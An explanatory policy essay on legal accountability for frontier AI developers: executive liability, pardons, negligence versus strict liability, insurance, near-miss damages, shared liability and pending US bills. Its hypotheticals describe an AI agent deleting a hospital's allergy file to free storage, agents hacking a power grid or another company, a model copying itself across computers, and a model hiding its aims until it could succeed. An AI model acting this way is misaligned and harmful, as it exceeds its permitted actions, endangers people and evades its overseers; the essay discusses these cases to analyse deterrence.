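A company could name a fairly powerless employee to take the blame. Sullivan, for example, had told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the breach, but prosecutors did not charge Kalanick. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the named owner of a decision to be senior enough to have real power over it, and say that companies should not be able to erase the record of responsibility by replacing that person. Legislators could also make the chief executive responsible for anything the company has not assigned to someone else. The "powerless" defence offers some further protection, because a safety chief who asked for a delay and was overruled could use it, and prosecutors would then have reason to look at whoever overruled the safety chief.

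The threat of prison may also make executives hide problems. A rule that punishes only those who knew, like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, gives them a reason not to ask about problems. Under the *Park* doctrine, ignorance is no defense, but an executive who discovers a violation may then expect to be punished for reporting it. Immunity for prompt reporting would help if it covered individuals as well as companies. It should not extend to someone who deliberately released a dangerous model.

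People who fear personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. An AI executive might likewise cancel a risky test that would have revealed a serious flaw. But an executive might also postpone a release until the evidence was better, which supporters of a slower pace would consider an advantage.

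Some executives might leave rather than accept the risk, and the most careful might go first because they would worry most about making a mistake. Many own enough shares to afford to leave. UK banks have kept filling their senior posts for ten years under the managers' regime, but a banker cannot easily do the same job outside it, whereas an AI developer could move its leaders to another country. Limiting personal duties to a few senior posts would at least spare most researchers, whose skills are harder to replace.

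### Who pays the fine, and who can cancel the sentence

A personal fine deters an executive less if the company pays it. Most of the leading American developers are incorporated in Delaware, where a company may pay an executive's legal costs and even criminal fines if the executive acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. Insurance often covers civil claims. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006) found only 13 cases over 25 years in which outside directors of US public companies had paid anything with their own money. Executives are more exposed than outside directors, but they often have the same protection.

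Legislators can restrict what a company pays on an executive's behalf. UK financial regulators, for example, do not allow a bank to pay a manager's regulatory fine. An executive sentenced to prison must serve the sentence personally, though the company may compensate them afterwards.

The US president can pardon people convicted of federal crimes. Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, pleaded guilty in 2023 to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, and served four months in prison. Trump pardoned him in October 2025. An AI executive with good connections in Washington might reasonably hope for the same treatment, which would make the threat of prison a weaker deterrent.

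The president cannot pardon state crimes, so an executive convicted under a California law could still go to prison unless the governor pardoned them. Congress could also let a regulator use a civil process to ban executives from senior posts at frontier developers. A presidential pardon would not lift such a ban, but a regulator who answered to the president might lift it or never impose one.

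## Can lawsuits make developers pay for the harm they cause?

People injured by an AI developer can sue it without waiting for a regulator or a prosecutor, and a presidential pardon for its executives would not cancel what the company owes them. If they can prove their case, they can make the developer pay for an ordinary accident. But a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns, and existing law has no good remedy for that.

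### One accident under three legal rules

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to manage its computers. One night the agent runs short of storage and deletes a file listing patients' allergies. The next morning a nurse gives penicillin to a woman who is allergic to it, and the reaction leaves her with brain damage. She sues the company that developed the model behind the agent. The rule the court applies determines what she has to prove.

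| Rule | What she must prove | How the developer could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer did not take reasonable care, and this caused her injury | By showing that its precautions were reasonable, even though they failed |
| Product liability | The model is a product, it was defective, and the defect caused her injury | By showing that no safer design was practical |
| Strict liability | The model caused her injury | By showing that something else caused it |

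A negligence case depends on what the developer did. The woman might argue that it should have tested how the agent behaves when storage runs out. The developer might reply that it ran thousands of tests and nobody could have thought of every situation. If the court accepts that, she gets nothing. She also needs evidence held by the developer. US courts can order a company to hand over documents, so the Future of Life Institute (2026) exaggerates in calling proof of negligence or a defect "an impossible burden" when the relevant choices are hidden inside a few laboratories. But she would need expensive experts to make sense of the documents.

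Product liability concerns the product rather than the company's conduct. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, an unsafe design or a missing warning. Copies of a model are identical, so claims against AI developers will mostly concern design and warnings. The woman could argue that the agent should have been designed to require a person's approval before deleting anything. Many states would require her to show that this alternative design was reasonable, which makes the claim similar to one for negligence.

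She would also have to persuade the court that a model is a product. Judges are unsure about this, and the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) criticizes that uncertainty. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide, but the two sides settled before trial.

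Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. US courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

### Why strict liability could slow development

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, the economist Steven Shavell (1980) compared the incentives that the two rules create. Both can make a company careful, but only strict liability also affects how much of an activity the company does. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* illustrates this with a driver who drives at a reasonable speed but makes trips of little value. The driver puts other people at risk on every trip, yet will probably never be liable under negligence.

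In this invented example, a developer is thinking of releasing three models. It takes every reasonable precaution, but each model still has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in harm, which is an expected harm of $200 million.

| Model | Profit before damages | Expected harm | Expected profit under negligence | Expected profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $500 million | $200 million | $500 million | $300 million |
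| Second | $300 million | $200 million | $300 million | $100 million |
| Third | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million | −$100 million |

Under negligence, the careful developer owes nothing, so it releases all three. Strict liability would make it pay for any harm it caused, so it drops the third, which would have earned less than the cost of the harm it risked. Strict liability could therefore slow development without any official setting the pace.

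How much the threat of lawsuits slows a developer depends on what the developer believes. A company that thinks its models are harmless expects to pay nothing, and will not slow down until it loses a case. The threat can also slow development too much, because a developer would pay for all the harm its models cause but collect only part of the benefit. If the third model were worth $500 million more to customers than they paid for it, cancelling it would make society worse off.

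Courts might not apply strict liability to AI without a new statute. According to Shavell (2018), they apply it only if an activity is highly dangerous even with reasonable care and is also uncommon. Only a few companies train frontier models, but more than a billion people use AI, so whether AI counts as uncommon could depend on whether the judge looks at training or use. Shavell thinks courts are wrong to require that the activity be uncommon, since a common activity can be just as dangerous as a rare one.

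### Harm larger than the company

All of this assumes the developer can pay. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets faces a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

A $3 billion safeguard that removed the risk entirely would leave society $7 billion better off but the company $2 billion worse off. The company would also gain nothing from a safeguard that reduced the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion, because it would be bankrupt either way. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed these incentives with a model of accidents and found that people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity. Strict liability therefore does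 less to limit that activity.

Losses on this scale are possible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A frontier developer may also be unable to pay as much as its market value suggests, since its share price would collapse after a disaster.

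### Four ways to make developers pay more

**Compulsory insurance.** A government could require companies to have insurance before they train frontier models. Insurers that could tell how careful each developer was would charge careless ones more. If insurers could not tell, insurance would make matters worse by protecting developers from the results of their own carelessness, as Shavell (2005) explains in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are sceptical of relying on insurers. The history of cyber insurance supports their view, because insurers have struggled to learn which precautions prevent attacks.

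No insurer could cover the whole risk. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about $715 billion in capital at the end of 2024, and that money also has to cover earthquakes and storms. If a developer had to buy $100 billion of cover, the insurance would pay only a tenth of the victims' losses in a trillion-dollar disaster.

**Punitive damages for near misses.** Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should charge developers for catastrophes that could have happened. When a model causes a small accident that could have been a disaster, the developer would pay for the actual damage and also for the risk it had taken with everyone else. The extra payment for each near miss would be

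D = H / n

where H is the harm that the developer could not pay for in a catastrophe and n is the number of near misses expected for each catastrophe. In the earlier example, the company could not pay $900 billion of the trillion. If there were 20 near misses for every catastrophe, it would owe an extra $45 billion for each one, which it could afford. If there were only five, it would owe $180 billion, and the problem would return.

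US courts could probably not award such sums today. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, though in 1993 it had let courts consider the harm that the conduct might have caused. If the July attack had cost Hugging Face $5 million (an invented figure), a ninefold limit would cap OpenAI's punitive damages at $45 million, a thousandth of the sum in the example. Legislators could give judges clearer authority but could not override the constitutional limit. Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026).

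**Shared liability.** Under Friedman's proposal, if one frontier developer could not pay for a catastrophe, the others would have to cover the rest. With five developers worth $100 billion each, victims could collect up to $500 billion. If one developer had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that large, each of the five would expect to lose $1 billion, so each would have good reason to watch its rivals. They might share safety techniques or insist on audits, perhaps with an antitrust exemption.

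A company might take more risks if it knew that its rivals would help to pay. Friedman would limit this by requiring the responsible company to spend all its own money first. Riskier companies would also owe a larger share, and Friedman suggests estimating risk from compute, the number of parameters in a model and AI revenue. These all measure size, so a company could reduce its share by growing more slowly but not by testing more thoroughly. A government might also refuse to collect the money after a disaster if collecting it would bankrupt every American developer.

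**AI developers could share liability, as US nuclear operators do.** Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, the operator of each large nuclear plant carries $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. With more than 90 reactors in the country, the insurance and these payments would together cover roughly $16 billion. Operators have never had to make the payments.

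The arrangement seems to have encouraged some mutual supervision. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and a poor rating from it can raise a plant's insurance premium. But the operators also had another reason to set it up, because they feared that regulators or the public would shut down the industry after another accident. The fund is small for a major disaster, since Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at close to $200 billion, and operators aren't liable for damage beyond the fund's limit. Congress created that limit because companies were reluctant to build reactors without it, so the act sped up the growth of nuclear power as well as providing compensation for accident victims.

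### Industries that lawsuits slowed

American companies shipped almost 18,000 light aircraft and other general aviation planes in 1978, but only 928 in 1994. From the late 1970s to the mid-1980s, manufacturers' yearly liability costs rose from about $24 million to more than $200 million, partly because people could sue over planes that were decades old. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and promised to start again if Congress limited its liability. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits over planes more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, and the industry shipped about 2,800 planes in 2000.

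Lawsuits probably caused a fair part of the decline, since Cessna kept its promise. But shipments never came close to their 1978 level again, which suggests that fuel prices, recession and a glut of used planes mattered too. The lawsuits may not have made flying safer. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that a plane became less likely to have an accident once it was too old for its manufacturer to be sued, apparently because owners and pilots took more care.

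Childhood vaccines are a clearer case of lawsuits making a useful product scarce. In the early 1980s parents began to sue over brain damage they blamed on the whooping cough component of the DTP vaccine. By 1985 they were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year, though later research found little good evidence that the vaccine caused the kind of injury many parents alleged. Two of the three companies selling the vaccine in the United States stopped in 1984, and officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses. The price rose from well under a dollar a dose at the start of the decade to more than $11 in 1986. Congress responded that year by creating a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates families without proof of fault and takes most cases out of the ordinary courts.

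Neither case has a control group, but a study of medical implants does. After an implant maker went bankrupt, patients sued the large chemical companies that had supplied it with materials, and some suppliers withdrew from the market. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) found that implant patenting then fell sharply compared with patenting of other medical technologies. More moderate liability may have the opposite effect. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that companies did more research as liability costs rose from a low level, and less only when they became very high.

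Frontier developers can bear much larger claims than a vaccine maker could. Aircraft makers' liability costs in the mid-1980s were about a seventh of their sales. OpenAI would have to pay roughly $7 billion a year to match that share, and no AI lawsuit has yet cost a developer close to that much. Like a ban on sales, lawsuits over released models would leave a developer free to use its models for research, unless it was liable for harm its internal models caused.

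### Bills that would expand liability

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two model bills for states. The first, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, declares developing, training and releasing a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity. The developer would be strictly liable if its models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries are added up over twelve months. The woman in the hospital could use the act if the same developer's models had seriously injured 499 other people that year. Otherwise she would have to rely on ordinary law.

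Victims could collect full damages from any developer that contributed to the model, and that developer could then seek a share from the others. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for any foreseeable catastrophe caused with them, which might well stop companies within reach of US courts from releasing weights. The act does not require insurance or create a fund, so a company with $100 billion that took a 1% risk of a trillion-dollar disaster would still expect to pay only $1 billion.

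The second bill would help the woman more. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would establish that a frontier model is a product, and would stop a developer from arguing in its defence that the model acted autonomously. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years. If a developer could not produce them, a court could assume they would have counted against it. This rule would ease her problem with evidence and make it risky for a company not to keep records.

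Some members of Congress have similar aims. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI and let private people sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy responds directly to attacks like the one on Hugging Face. It would make developers liable for hacking by their agents if the developers had reason to know the agents could hack and did not take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. This is close to a negligence rule, so it would make developers more careful but do little to limit how many agents they build.

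The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November, would rely on the government rather than victims to hold developers accountable. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention lawsuits by injured people. But states could adopt stronger protections, so one of them could perhaps add strict liability.

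### Bills that would limit it

Other proposals offer developers protection from lawsuits if they take steps to improve safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes liability as a stick and immunity as a carrot. Immunity can encourage openness, just as leniency can for pilots who report their own mistakes.

Dean Ball set out a version of this exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies licensed by the government would certify developers that met their safety standards. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. It would know in advance what it had to do, whereas under negligence law a jury decides years later what would have been reasonable. But victims would bear the cost of anything the certifier missed,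 and a certifier that depended on developers' fees would be tempted to go easy on them, as Gujarat's pollution auditors were with the firms they audited. Ball's separate draft statute would preserve the states' common law, which covers most injury claims.

SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in April 2026, would require much less of developers in return for protection from liability. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield a developer from liability for a "critical harm" unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by an AI acting autonomously in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety plan and a report on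 the model, and follow the plan before releasing the model. It could skip these steps for a model that it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

Suppose an AI agent hacks a power grid on its own and 120 people die. The table shows whether the developer would have to pay.

| Rule | Developer took reasonable care | Developer was careless | Developer was reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
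| Ordinary negligence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No | No, if it published and followed its plan | Yes |

If the careless developer's agent had killed 99 people and injured nobody else, SB 3444 would protect the developer only if the property damage reached $1 billion. The bill would therefore remove liability for the largest accidents, where deterrence is already weakest because there is a limit to what a company can pay.

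OpenAI said that the bill would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind does not usually matter in law when it does something highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Experts expected the bill to fail, and Illinois has since enacted its audit law, SB 315. No known AI incident has yet caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted in November. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably have fallen outside both SB 3444 and the institute's catastrophe bill.

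### A catastrophe that no payment can repair

If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to award or receive damages. Damages would be nearly as useless if people permanently lost control of AI systems that ran the economy or the army.

Liability can discourage a company from risking a disaster it would survive, and supporters can argue that this matters more than compensation. But the threat of a lawsuit gives a company no reason to avoid causing extinction, because it would pay nothing afterward. Its leaders have an obvious personal reason to avoid extinction, but this has not stopped them from racing. According to Friedman, Amodei has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, and he runs a frontier developer anyway.

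Weil's near-miss damages are a better answer, because a court could collect them before an extinction. The amount would be very hard to set, because nobody has evidence of how many near misses to expect for each extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, somewhat less than US agencies assume, extinction would cost $80,000 trillion. A judge who expected one extinction for every million near misses would charge $80 billion each time, and a judge who expected one for every 100 million would charge $800 million. The method also works only if small accidents come first, and a model that hid its aims until it could succeed might not cause any.

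The remaining reply is to combine liability with rules that apply before harm occurs. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that liability works better when companies know more about a risk than regulators do, and that regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. A developer knows far more than any official about how its agent handles a full disk, so the threat of the hospital patient's lawsuit is a sensible way to make the developer careful. But if a model might copy itself across the world's computers, a government would need the power to stop the company before it ran the model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) also wants to combine the two approaches, with liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption, as a backstop to government testing.
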